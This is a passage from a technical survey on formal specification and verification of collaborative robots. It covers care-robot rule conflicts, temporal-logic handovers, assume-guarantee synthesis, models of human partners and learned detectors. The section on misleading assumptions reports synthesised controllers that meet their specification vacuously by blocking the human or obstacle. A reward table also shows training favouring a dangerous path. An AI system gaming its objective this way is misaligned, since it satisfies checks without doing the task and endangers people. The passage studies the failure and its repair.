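Both rules look reasonable, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the first rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person needs it most. The rules can also contradict each other. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds thirty seconds later, one rule requires the robot to call and the other forbids it. Calinescu and colleagues describe software that finds such faults automatically. One tool compares rules in pairs and would report this contradiction. Another checks whether the whole set still allows the robot to fulfil its purpose.

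They repair the first rule by applying the ban only to a responsive person and by shortening it to one minute. The first change requires a new capability, since the robot now has to ask whether the person is all right and recognise an answer. The second leaves the robot at least one minute to respond to the smoke alarm, but the rule then protects a refusal for only one minute.

The order of exceptions matters too. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid that guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals. By default, when a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. There are three exceptions:

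1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input on a screen.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

When more than one exception is true, the last one applies. De Sanctis and colleagues also say that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, but the order of the exceptions alone does not ensure this. If a patient reports knee pain straight away, the third exception is true and the robot alerts the nurse without encouraging the patient first. Most patients would probably prefer that, but it is not the behaviour the designers describe.

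Rules for collaboration are also hard to write down because they use vague words such as "undressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, and opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The user gives each kind of garment a value between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for counting as dressed. In their example, a top counts 0.4, trousers count 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, so a person wearing both is dressed and a person wearing only one is not. Users can therefore define "dressed" differently, and each definition is precise enough to check. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them shut, so it does opposite things for a user at 0.79 and a user at 0.80.

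### Failures of different weight

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a discourtesy and an injury both count simply as violations. STL's satisfaction margin seems to let the engineer rank violations, provided they make different units comparable, for example by dividing each shortfall by its limit.

A robot might have to keep its arm at least 50 cm from a busy worker and open its gripper only when the worker grips the part with at least 30 newtons. If the arm comes within 30 cm, it misses the limit by 40%. If the gripper opens at 29 newtons, it misses by only about 3%, but the part falls on the worker's foot. Coming too close is by far the worse failure by this measure. A better formula would have to account for the consequences of a failure, and so for how heavy the part is, what lies beneath it, and whether the worker will trust the robot the next day. Kress-Gazit and colleagues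 note that a dropped load might affect the collaboration for a long time, whereas briefly intruding on personal space may not matter.

They propose metrics or partial orders for such failures. A partial order can leave some pairs of failures unranked. Everyone at the bench may agree that dropping a casting is worse than dropping a glove or interrupting the worker, but not on which of those two is worse. A robot can use this order to avoid risking the casting, but it needs some other rule to choose between the two lesser failures.

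### When requirements conflict

Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that the safest way to merge onto a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road that may mean waiting for ever. The robot at the bench has the same problem. Suppose the worker asks for a part while resting one hand in the shared zone. The robot then has three options.

| Option | Speed near the hand | Delivery after |
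|---|---|---|
| Wait until the hand leaves | 0 cm/s | 90 s |
| Creep into the zone | 5 cm/s | 20 s |
| Move normally | 100 cm/s | 10 s |

With strict priorities, the robot compares options by the most important requirement and uses the next one only to break ties. If low speed near the hand comes first, the robot waits as long as the hand is there. If delivery comes first, it moves at normal speed. Neither order makes it move slowly, although many workers would choose that.

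With weights, the robot adds up the penalties for each option, for example the delay in seconds plus w times the speed in cm/s, and picks the lowest total. If w = 1, waiting scores 90, creeping 25 and moving at full speed 110, so the robot creeps in. It makes the same choice for any w between about 0.1 and 14, so the engineer does not need an exact value. But with weights, enough of a minor benefit can outweigh a serious risk. If the arm cannot creep and w = 1, the robot will move past the hand at full speed once the expected wait exceeds 110 seconds. Kim and colleagues use weights to balance accurate movement against the patient's participation, where such trade-offs are less worrying.

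A permitted violation specifies when a rule may give way and how far. The engineer could allow the arm to move with a hand in the zone, but only after waiting thirty seconds and never faster than 5 cm/s, however long the delay. The part then arrives after fifty seconds. However, someone has to foresee the conflict and get the worker to agree to the exception. De Sanctis and colleagues provide a similar device, "within … otherwise", which gives the robot a fallback when it cannot perform a duty in time. At the bench, the robot could deliver within sixty seconds or otherwise ask the worker to clear the zone, which would leave the stopping rule intact. Where such a fallback exists, it is better than any of the three options in the table.

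### Handovers in signal temporal logic

The most detailed attempt to specify a handover is by Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, from 2019. They divide the task into phases and give each phase a deadline in STL. When the robot is the giver, the main formulas are, in simplified notation:

- Pick-up: `G(on_ground ⇒ F[0,t5] at_object)`, and a similar formula gives the robot t6 seconds to grasp the object.
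- Reach: `G(start ⇒ F[0,t7] at_handover_place)`
- Transfer: `G(shared ⇒ F[0,t8] gripper_open)`
- Retreat: `G(with_person ⇒ F[0,t9] at_home)`

Here `shared` means that both partners hold the object. A robot with a force sensor detects this from how much of the object's weight it still carries. Four more deadlines, t1 to t4, apply when the robot is the receiver. Users can change the deadlines and choose between strategies. In a reactive strategy, the robot starts to reach only when the person's hand is within a set distance, while in a proactive strategy it doesn't wait for the hand. In either case, the robot can aim for a fixed place or for the person's hand, which gives four strategies for each role. Within a role, the strategies differ only in the formula for the reach phase.

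A program synthesises the controller while the robot moves. Every 0.2 seconds, it predicts the path of the person's hand from its recent motion and computes a sequence of movements that meets the deadlines with as little motion as possible. The robot carries out only the first movement before the program starts again with new measurements. If the program finds no solution, the robot stops. The robot is therefore guaranteed to meet its deadlines as long as the person's behaviour allows it.

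Kshirsagar and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They took 72 giving motions from a public database of handovers between people and counted how often the program found a solution.

| Speed limit | 1 s to reach | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 14.3% | 91.4% | 100% | not reported |
| 0.5 m/s | not reported | 2.9% | 82.9% | 97.1% |

An engineer can read from this what a lower speed limit costs in time. At 0.5 m/s, a two-second deadline is almost always impossible.

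The formulas cover timing and position well, but they omit the release rule from the bench, that the gripper must not open before the person has hold of the object. The synthesised controller's cost function discourages early opening because it penalises motion, including the gripper's, but the specification does not forbid it. The transfer formula is also wrong when the worker steadies the part with one hand while clearing a space for it. Both partners are then holding the part, so the formula requires the robot to let go within t8 seconds.

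Three years later, Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues (2022) ran a user study, reported in *Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers*, in which participants set time limits for a real arm. These controllers used timing constraints in numerical optimisation rather than STL. Participants packed mock vaccine vials, and the robot had to hand over each vial within a certain range of times. They had five minutes to set the controller and then received 18 vials. In two experiments, each with 30 participants in the analysis, participants compared a timing controller with a standard controller whose speed depends on the distance to the hand.

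The timing controller in the first experiment moved the arm as smoothly as possible. In the round without a bonus for speed, it failed in 2.77 of 18 handovers on average, against 1.87 for the standard controller, and participants rated their experience with the two equally. The second experiment's timing controller kept the gripper as close to the hand as possible throughout the movement and let participants set a delay before the start. It failed 1.93 times against 2.97, and participants rated working with it 5.72 points against 4.78. They also rated it as more efficient, although the round took longer, 268 seconds against 246. One participant liked that the robot "basically put the tubes into my hand".

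Both timing controllers had a time limit that users could set, but only one improved on the standard controller, so the ratings depended on more than the time limits. The style of movement may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments also differed in their participants and in the messages the robot gave.

### A few hard limits and the rest to taste

Many tasks may not need these harder specifications. At a bench, engineers can set a few hard limits on speed, distance and force, and let workers adjust everything else to their taste. The second experiment gives this view some support. Of its 30 participants, 28 were not engineers, and most of them could set up the better controller in five minutes, although four had more than ten failures in a round. Hard limits are also easier to validate than a formula for courtesy, which may hold everyone to one designer's idea of good manners.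 Each new rule can also contradict an existing one, as the smoke alarm rule did.

This approach works when the person the robot affects notices a problem and can correct it. A worker who finds the arm too fast can slow it down. But a patient who gets too much help may enjoy it and never reduce it, and an unconscious person cannot adjust the robot. For those cases, someone has to write the requirement down beforehand, even if the first version is wrong.

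## Assumptions about the human partner

A robot arm can keep to limits on speed and force by itself, but it cannot hand over a bracket unless the worker takes it. Engineers handle this dependence with assume-guarantee reasoning, which means stating their assumptions about the robot's inputs and proving that the robot satisfies its specification whenever those assumptions hold. At a shared bench, many of the inputs come from a person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues regard it as an open challenge to find assumptions that capture how people behave and are still simple enough for a proof.

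### When no controller can comply

A specification is realisable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes synthesis as a game in which the surroundings use every permitted move to make the specification false. Engineers therefore have to state assumptions that would seem too obvious to mention to a colleague. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Without assumptions, the synthesis tool reports that no controller can comply, because a wall might move and hit the robot. Once the engineer adds the assumption that walls cannot move, the tool finds a controller.

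The worker can also make it impossible for the robot to satisfy both the stopping rule, `G(hand ⇒ stopped)`, and the delivery rule, `G(request ⇒ F delivery)`. Suppose that in each one-second turn of a shift, the worker either has a hand in the shared zone or doesn't, and the arm then moves or stays still. The arm can respond second because the sensor strip around the zone detects a hand before it enters. The worker asks for a bracket, then puts a hand in the zone and never removes it. The robot breaks the stopping rule if the arm moves, and the delivery rule if the arm never moves, because the bracket stays on the rack.

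No real worker would keep a hand in the zone forever, so the engineer adds the assumption `G F ¬hand`, which means that at every moment a hand-free turn still lies ahead. The engineer also assumes that the worker eventually takes the part. This is written `G(offered ⇒ F holds)`, where `offered` means that the arm is holding out a part in the zone.

Delivery now follows, provided that the arm resumes each movement where it stopped:

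1. Suppose the arm needs twelve turns of movement to fetch a bracket and bring it to the zone.
2. It moves only in hand-free turns, so it never breaks the stopping rule.
3. `G F ¬hand` supplies hand-free turns without end. After every request there will be a twelfth one, and the arm then holds out the bracket.
4. The worker eventually takes hold of the bracket, by the other assumption. The gripper opens, which the stopping and release rules allow, and the worker has the bracket.

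The argument fails if the arm returns to the rack after every interruption. The worker could then reach in each time the arm had moved for eleven turns, and the bracket would never arrive even though the zone was repeatedly free of hands.

Even with an arm that resumes, the proof does not limit how long delivery takes. If the zone is hand-free for one second an hour, delivering the bracket takes twelve hours. To guarantee delivery within sixty seconds, the engineer needs stronger assumptions, such as that the zone is hand-free for at least twelve of the fifty seconds after a request and that the worker takes an offered part within eight seconds. A monitor can detect when the worker breaks these stronger assumptions, but it can never establish that `G F ¬hand` is false, because the worker may still withdraw the hand.

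### How an assumption can mislead

People do not always behave as the specification assumes. A worker may steady a casting in the zone for five minutes while tightening a bolt, or reach across the robot's moving arm. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for human-robot collaboration, includes tests in which a person disrupts the robot's task. Under the tested policies, the robot often continued with its original plan and came unsafely close to the person.

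An assumption can also look harmless until the robot runs in the real world. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), the developers assumed that the distance sensor would report a clear path immediately after a turn. They found nothing wrong when they inspected the synthesised controller, but when the forklift ran on a real floor, it turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. Under the weaker assumption that the sensor would eventually report a clear path after a turn, the forklift turned once and then waited for the obstacle to disappear. The developers found a realistic assumption too complicated to express.

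A false assumption may leave the robot's behaviour unconstrained. Synthesis tools commonly take a formula of the form A ⇒ G, meaning that if the assumptions A hold, the guarantees G hold. If A is false, the formula is vacuously true whatever the robot does. Suppose A states that the worker never blocks the zone for more than fifty seconds after a request. A single longer blockage makes A false for the whole run, so the robot satisfies A ⇒ G even if it never delivers another part.

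Engineers can limit this damage by attaching the condition to each request, so that a blockage excuses only the deliveries it delays. They can also take the stopping rule out of the implication and require "the stopping rule, and if A then delivery". A blocked zone then excuses a late bracket, but the robot must still obey the stopping rule. That rule still depends on its own assumption about how fast hands move.

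A synthesised robot may make A false itself. Suppose that in the engineer's model a worker who grips a part holds it until the gripper opens. The robot offers a bracket, waits until the worker grips it, and never opens the gripper. The worker's hand stays in the zone for ever, so `G F ¬hand` is false and the robot is not required to deliver the bracket. The arm stands still and the gripper stays shut, so the robot also satisfies the stopping and release rules. A tool that checks only the formula treats this controller and a helpful one as equally acceptable.

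*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that an existing tool regularly produces such controllers. Its example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where a robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners repeatedly. Walls separate the upper corners from the lower ones, so the robot has to change rows in the middle. A moving obstacle shares the maze and could make the task impossible by staying in the middle. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle repeatedly visits the other two corners.

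The tool slugs returned a controller that makes the robot wait until the obstacle has moved to the upper row. The robot then enters the lower left corner, which the obstacle needs to visit, and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't start moving immediately, the robot parks in the middle instead. In both cases the obstacle can no longer do what the specification assumes, so the robot satisfies the specification without doing its task.

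### Leaving the other party a way to cooperate

Majumdar and colleagues repair this by requiring the controller to be non-conflicting. After any finite beginning of a run, the surroundings must still have some continuation in which they fulfil their "again and again" assumptions. Let L(f) be the set of runs that a controller f allows, L(A) the set of runs that satisfy these assumptions, and pre(X) the set of finite beginnings of the runs in X. The requirement is

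pre(L(f)) = pre(L(f) ∩ L(A))

The robot that never lets go of the bracket fails this test, because once the worker takes hold, no continuation contains a hand-free turn. LTL cannot express this requirement, since an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time and the requirement concerns what else could still happen at each point of a run.

The ordinary algorithm builds up a set of states from which the robot can win. It accepts a state if the robot can force progress towards its goal or can prevent the environment from ever reaching the environment's goal. The new algorithm accepts a state of the second kind only if some possible move, by either side, still leads towards the robot's goal.

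On the original maze and larger versions of it, the ordinary algorithm always returned a controller that blocked the obstacle. For a maze with twenty rows, it took 21 seconds and produced a controller with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced one with 5,799 states. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the ordinary algorithm took 37 seconds on that maze and the new one took 163. The extra time is worthwhile because the new algorithm produces a controller that does the task.

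Even a non-conflicting controller only has to leave a way out that exists in the model. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a real obstacle in the upper row might have to return to the lower left corner to recharge before continuing to the upper right. The robot waiting in the middle would then block its way. At the bench, the worker's only way out might be to drop a heavy casting. In the model, this would count as a continuation with a free hand, although no worker would choose it.

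### What a guarantee means under different models of a person

Tumova and colleagues find that researchers model people as adversaries, as collaborators or as agents with uncertain behaviour. This choice changes what the guarantee means.

| Model of the worker | What the guarantee means | When it no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every run complies, whatever the worker does within the assumptions. | The worker does something outside the assumptions. |
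| Fixed probabilities | A run complies with at least a stated probability if the worker behaves as the model predicts. | The worker has different habits. |
| Learned model | The error from learning stays below a stated size, with a stated confidence. | The data came from other people, or from the same people before they changed. |
| Running confidence estimate | The estimated risk of each planned position stays below a limit, given how well recent predictions have worked. | The worker changes behaviour faster than the robot can update, or acts more dangerously than the least confident prediction allows for. |

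A worst-case guarantee covers even a worker who reaches in at the most awkward moment every time, so nobody needs to know how often workers do foolish things, but the robot has to stop often. If the worker's actions are given fixed probabilities instead, the robot can take account of what people usually do, but the resulting safety figure depends on those probabilities. The average safety figure of 97% for the welding cell applies to an operator who chooses actions at random, and safety may be much better or worse with a real operator who always takes the same shortcut.

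Probabilities for a collaborator's actions are particularly hard to find, because a person's behaviour depends on the robot's, which the engineer has not designed yet. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by first assuming that the person can control the robot as well. The method computes the value of each joint action, and then derives a model of the person alone. The modelled person takes only the best actions when a parameter T is 0, and also takes worse ones when T is higher. The robot's policy is the best response to a mixture of such people with different preferences.

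The test was a computer game on a grid of four by three cells. A person and a robot have to repair two broken devices together, and the robot has to maintain a third alone. For each repair, the person must first fetch a component from a toolbox, and then both must be at the device and act at the same time. The robot doesn't know which device the person prefers to repair first. Ten participants played eight rounds of at most 30 steps with each of three robot policies. The middle column gives the results with simulated people, who were rather erratic (T = 0.5).

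| Model person behind the robot's policy | Success with simulated people | Success with participants |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 14% | 16% |
| T = 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| T = 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

Participants often forgot to fetch a component and had to go back for it. The T = 0 policy did not account for this mistake and got stuck, whereas the other two policies usually recovered. No participant chose the T = 0 robot as the most comfortable partner. A policy that assumed the person would follow a jointly optimal plan never succeeded with the simulated people.

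The large gap between T = 0 and the other policies is convincing, even with only ten participants. The gap between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of eighty, which is too small to establish which degree of erratic behaviour fits people best. Nobody could get hurt in the game, so participants might behave differently beside a moving robot arm. "Robust" here means that the policy works on average across many kinds of behaviour, but it may not work with a particular person.

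Engineers can also learn the probabilities from data. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (Zheng, Wu and Lin, 2018) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model whose states the robot has to infer from what it senses. In the paper's driving simulator, the hidden states correspond to what the driver is doing, such as turning or answering a phone, and the observations come from markers on the driver's hands and the steering wheel. The method learns the number of hidden states from the data and gives a confidence interval for each probability of moving between states.

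The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct". With enough data, the robot's expected reward is "approximately" the best possible, meaning within ε of it. This holds "probably", meaning with at least a chosen level of confidence, because the training data may be unrepresentative by chance. A standard bound shows that 738 independent observations of the person in a given state are enough to estimate a single probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Because the guarantee is about reward, a robot that is close to the best average reward may still break a safety rule unacceptably often, unless the reward penalises that heavily.

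A more recent approach, used in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), predicts where a person's joints will be with a learned model and puts a margin around each predicted position. It uses conformal prediction, which sets each margin from the model's past errors so that it contains the true position with a chosen frequency. A safety program then checks the robot's planned movement against all the space the body might occupy. The chosen frequency is reliable only if the person moves much like the people whose data were used to set the margins.

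### A robot that doubts its own predictions

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot estimate while it works how far it can trust its model. The model assigns a value Q(x, u) to each action u that a person could take in position x. For someone walking to a known place, the most direct step has the highest value. The predicted probability of an action is

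P(u | x, β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

where the sum runs over all actions u′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the prediction concentrates on the action with the highest value. Researchers often interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model. A person who walks around spilt coffee looks irrational only to a robot that doesn't know about the coffee.

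The robot holds a belief b(β), a probability for each of about ten possible values of β. After every observed action it applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′)

where the sum runs over all values β′. Values of β that made the observed action likely gain weight, and the others lose it. Between observations the robot also evens out its belief slightly, so that old evidence counts for less.

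Suppose the robot at the bench expects the worker's hand to move towards a tray of screws. Moving towards the tray has the value −1 and moving away from it −2. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 3 and initially assigns each a probability of 50%. A move away has a probability of 50% if β = 0 but only about 5% if β = 3. When the hand moves away, the probability assigned to β = 3 drops from 50% to about 9%, and a second such move lowers it to 1%. After the first move alone, the predicted chance that the hand will next go towards the tray falls from 73% to 54%, so the robot has to allow for both directions.

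Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone crossing the same room. They compared the updating method with fixed β values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which came closer to the people. When people headed for an unknown destination, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster.

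The safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the drone takes the risk of a whole path to be the highest risk at any single moment. It rejects any planned position where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%, but if ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the risk for the path can be anywhere between 1% and 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic, and rely on the drone to change its plan as the risk rises. They also assume that the person does not react to the drone, which may be reasonable for a small drone in a room but is clearly false for a handover.

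When confidence is low, the robot also models the person as moving at random, not as moving dangerously. Even at β = 0, it treats a sudden grab towards the gripper as no more likely than any other movement. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a similar update to adjust the region that the person might reach, so the robot keeps clear of a larger area when its predictions fail. An engineer still has to choose the lowest value of β, which determines how much unexpected movement the robot guards against.

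### People differ, and they change

Engineers can reasonably use one model for all robots of the same type, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that there is no model of a typical human. Sometimes a few types are enough to cover the differences between people. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) report that people could complete a task in many ways but mostly followed a few strategies. The researchers sorted people into types by strategy, so the robot only had to infer a new worker's type. This saves a lot of training, as long as the new worker belongs to one of the known types.

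The same person also changes over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention fatigue between morning and evening, and abilities that improve or decline over months. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of the child with a mobility device, whose perception, thinking, emotions and movement all develop, and note that such changes can be gradual, sudden or recurring. A model can account for recurring fatigue by recording the time of day, but a sudden injury immediately makes earlier data misleading.

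One way to keep a guarantee is to model how the person changes. Wu, Hu and Lin (2017), in *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, treat trust and fatigue as states of the person, whose probabilities of changing depend on who does which task and how well the robot performs. Their program divides assembly work between person and robot to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula and keep the average cost of each work cycle low. It can learn the unknown probabilities with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. But the probabilities must stay fixed, so the model can represent a worker getting tired but not one who starts to tire more quickly. Wu and colleagues also assume that the robot can observe trust and fatigue perfectly in real time, which they name as the method's limitation.

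Robots also influence these changes. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a person who steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles when the robot has reason to fetch the one on the right first. The arm first moves straight ahead while the robot monitors the joystick. If the person follows its lead, the robot goes for the bottle on the right. If the person insists on the left, the robot gives way to keep the person's trust. This is mutual adaptation, in which the robot estimates how willing the person is to change and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly.

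In one set of experiments, teams performed better when the robot and the person adapted to each other than when the robot simply followed the person, and people trusted the two robots about equally. Teams performed best with a robot that ignored the person, since it always went for the better goal, but people trusted it less. Mutual adaptation also makes guarantees harder to give, because people adapt to one version of the robot, and a description of how they behave with it may be wrong for the next version.

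### When success makes an assumption false

Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people become less cautious with machines as they get to know them, cutting corners and leaving less room around obstacles. An assumption about how carefully people act can therefore become false after a month because the robot has worked well.

The proof of the stopping rule at the bench assumes a 30 cm sensor strip, an arm that stops within 0.2 seconds and hands that move no faster than 1 m/s. On the first day, the worker watches the arm and reaches in at 0.6 m/s, taking half a second to cross the strip. The arm stops in time, then and on the next thousand reaches, so the worker concludes that there is no need to watch or wait. A month later, while chatting to a colleague, the worker reaches in at 1.6 m/s, faster than the proof assumes, and crosses the strip in less than 0.19 seconds, so the hand enters the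 zone while the arm is still moving.

The robot has not changed, and the measurements from the first day were correct, but they described a worker who was still wary of the arm. The assumption behind the delivery rule can gradually become false in the same way. Once the worker knows that the arm always waits, they may get comfortable resting a hand in the shared zone, and deliveries then take longer.

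It is risky to assume that a worker will become cautious again after seeing the robot make a mistake. *FormIDEAble* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to follow rescue robots in emergencies even after seeing the robots behave incorrectly.

Engineers can base safety assumptions on workers' physical limits, because experience with a robot changes a worker's habits much more than how fast the worker can reach. If no worker can reach faster than 3 m/s, a strip wider than 60 cm protects even a careless worker. But the robot arm then stops whenever a hand comes within 60 cm of the zone, which may be most of the time at a crowded bench. Alternatively, engineers can keep a narrower strip and use a monitor to record how fast hands cross it. A rise in typical speed from 0.6 to 0.9 m/s over two weeks is a warning that the worker will soon exceed the speed assumed for that strip, and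 the engineer can respond before a hand meets a moving robot arm.

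## Behaviour that is learned rather than programmed

In the bench proofs so far, an engineer wrote the rules and then checked a controller against them. When a robot learns its policy, people instead supply a training signal, such as a reward or a set of demonstrations, and a program adjusts the policy until it fits that signal. The signal serves as the specification, even if nobody thinks of it as one. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that the only stated requirement for some tasks is now that the system should match what people do. They add that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency rather than by what the people concerned need.

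### What a training signal leaves open

In each row of the following table, two behaviours fit the training signal equally well, but the worker wants only the first.

| Training signal | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: 10 points for a delivered part, minus 1 point per second | The arm carries the part around the worker's forearm in 8 seconds. | The arm carries the part over the worker's forearm in 8 seconds. |
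| Demonstrations: 20 handovers with the worker always standing in the same place | The arm offers the part at the worker's right hand. | The arm offers the part at a fixed spot on the bench. |
| Correction: the worker pushes the arm 10 cm lower while it carries a casting | The arm carries heavy parts lower. | The arm carries everything lower and knocks over the screw tray. |
| Instruction: "Give me the brackets one at a time." | The arm waits until the worker has fitted one bracket before it offers the next. | The arm offers the next bracket as soon as the worker has taken the first. |

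The reward can score any run, so it is as precise as a formula. It gives both paths 2 points because it has no term for forearms. If the path over the forearm took seven seconds, it would score 3 points, and training would favour it. A formula with the same omission would permit the dangerous path but not favour it.

Demonstrations cover only some situations. Another hundred handovers from the same place would not distinguish the two behaviours, but one handover with the worker at the other end of the bench would. The correction shows that the worker disliked the arm's height at one moment, but not whether the weight of the casting was the reason. A colleague would interpret the instruction by watching how the worker builds the machine.

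If the training signal is consistent with two behaviours, which one the robot learns depends on the design of the network, its random starting weights or the order of the examples. Two robots trained on the same demonstrations may therefore act differently once the worker moves. Such gaps are also hard to find by inspection, because nobody will notice the problem with the forearm without imagining the arm above it. Some methods infer an explicit formula from demonstrations, which people can at least read.

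### Learned detectors inside written rules

A written rule can also depend on training, because the robot may have to learn to recognise when the rule's propositions are true. To follow the release rule, `G(release ⇒ holds)`, the robot must detect whether the worker holds the part. Tumova and colleagues use a labelling function, which assigns to each state the propositions that are true in it, such as "The robot is at a safe distance from a human". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the labelling function as a classifier. At a real bench, it might be a neural network trained on camera images and force readings.

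Let `holds_det` be true when the detector reports a hold. An engineer who verifies the controller proves

`G(release ⇒ holds_det)`

The release rule follows only if the detector is right whenever the gripper opens. That is an empirical claim about a trained network, and the proof does not support it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot makes 400 handovers per shift and works 220 shifts a year. In every handover, the worker touches the part at one moment without holding it, and the detector wrongly reports a hold in one in a thousand of these cases. Suppose also that a hand enters the shared zone 40 times per shift while the arm is moving, and that a second detector misses one in a thousand of these entries. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

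| Rule | Dangerous error | Chance of a shift without a violation | Expected violations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule | The detector reports a hold that isn't there. | 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67% | 88 |
| Stopping rule | The detector misses a hand. | 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 96% | 8.8 |

What was proved about the symbols is true in every run, but the robot still drops 88 parts a year. The two rules are vulnerable to opposite errors because `holds` is to the right of the arrow and `hand` is to the left. A false report of a hold permits an action that the rule should forbid, whereas a missed hand means that the rule no longer requires the robot to stop. The engineer therefore needs to know the rate of the dangerous error for each rule, not just the detector's overall accuracy.

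A more cautious hold detector would cause fewer dropped parts but miss more real holds. If it missed one real hold in twenty, the robot would fail to release the part in 20 of the 400 handovers, and those deliveries would be late or fail. The engineer could also require a force sensor and a camera to agree. If each were wrong once in a thousand times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only once in a million. But a worker who bumps the part with a half-closed hand might make both wrong at once.

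Errors also tend to cluster. A detector with an error rate of one in a thousand may fail at random, or it may fail every time for one worker with dark gloves. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe programs that detected COVID-19 in X-ray images with high accuracy by exploiting irrelevant features of the data. A hold detector could similarly learn to recognise the usual position of the worker's elbow. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need 2,995 cases without an error, and the result applies only to people and parts like those in the test.

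Some learning methods allow for uncertain labels. Manganaris and colleagues describe algorithms that train a policy in a model where each proposition is true only with some probability. This helps if the probabilities are right, but someone has to measure those too.

### When the right explanation is missing

A robot that learns from demonstrations usually chooses the explanation that fits them best from a set of possible ones. An engineer fixes this set beforehand, often by listing features, which are measurable aspects of a movement such as its speed or its distance from a laptop. The robot then learns how much each feature matters to the person. If the person cares about something that is not on the list, no amount of data will lead the robot to the right explanation.

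Keeping a probability for every explanation does not solve this. Suppose a robot considers two explanations equally likely at first. The worker's demonstration has a probability of 0.0009 under one and 0.0001 under the other. Bayes' rule gives the first explanation a probability of 90%, even though the demonstration is very unlikely under that explanation. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the rule only compares the explanations with each other.

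Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot also estimate whether any of its explanations is good. They use the confidence parameter β that Fisac and colleagues applied to people's walking. Let Φ(x) be the list of feature values of a movement x, and θ the list of weights. The probability that a person demonstrates x is

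P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where θ·Φ(x) is the cost of the movement and the sum runs over alternative movements x′, in practice 1,500 sampled ones. The robot updates its belief about θ and β together. If some θ explains the demonstration well, that θ gains probability together with a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all θ at the lowest values of β. The method fixes the length of θ, because otherwise doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling β.

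In the tests, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to every explanation, because its model did not include distance from the person.

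The method failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the movements that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. It would have behaved well until someone moved the laptop. Confidence can also be too low, even when the robot has the right feature. People who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the formula for that feature favours an immediate drop to table height, so the robot was unsure after a single demonstration and needed all 12 to identify the feature clearly.

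Bobu and colleagues also tested physical corrections, which the robot judges by their efficiency. A wish to lower the arm explains a push straight down well, but a mostly sideways push that lowers the arm a little probably has another purpose. Twelve further participants corrected either the height of the cup, which the robot knew about, or its tilt, which it did not. A standard learner treated the tilt corrections as information about height and began to move up and down erratically. The robot with the confidence estimate made significantly smaller errors on the tilt tasks and did as well as the standard learner on the height tasks. It still did not learn to keep the cup upright, because a low confidence estimate can only lead it to ignore a correction or to stop and ask.

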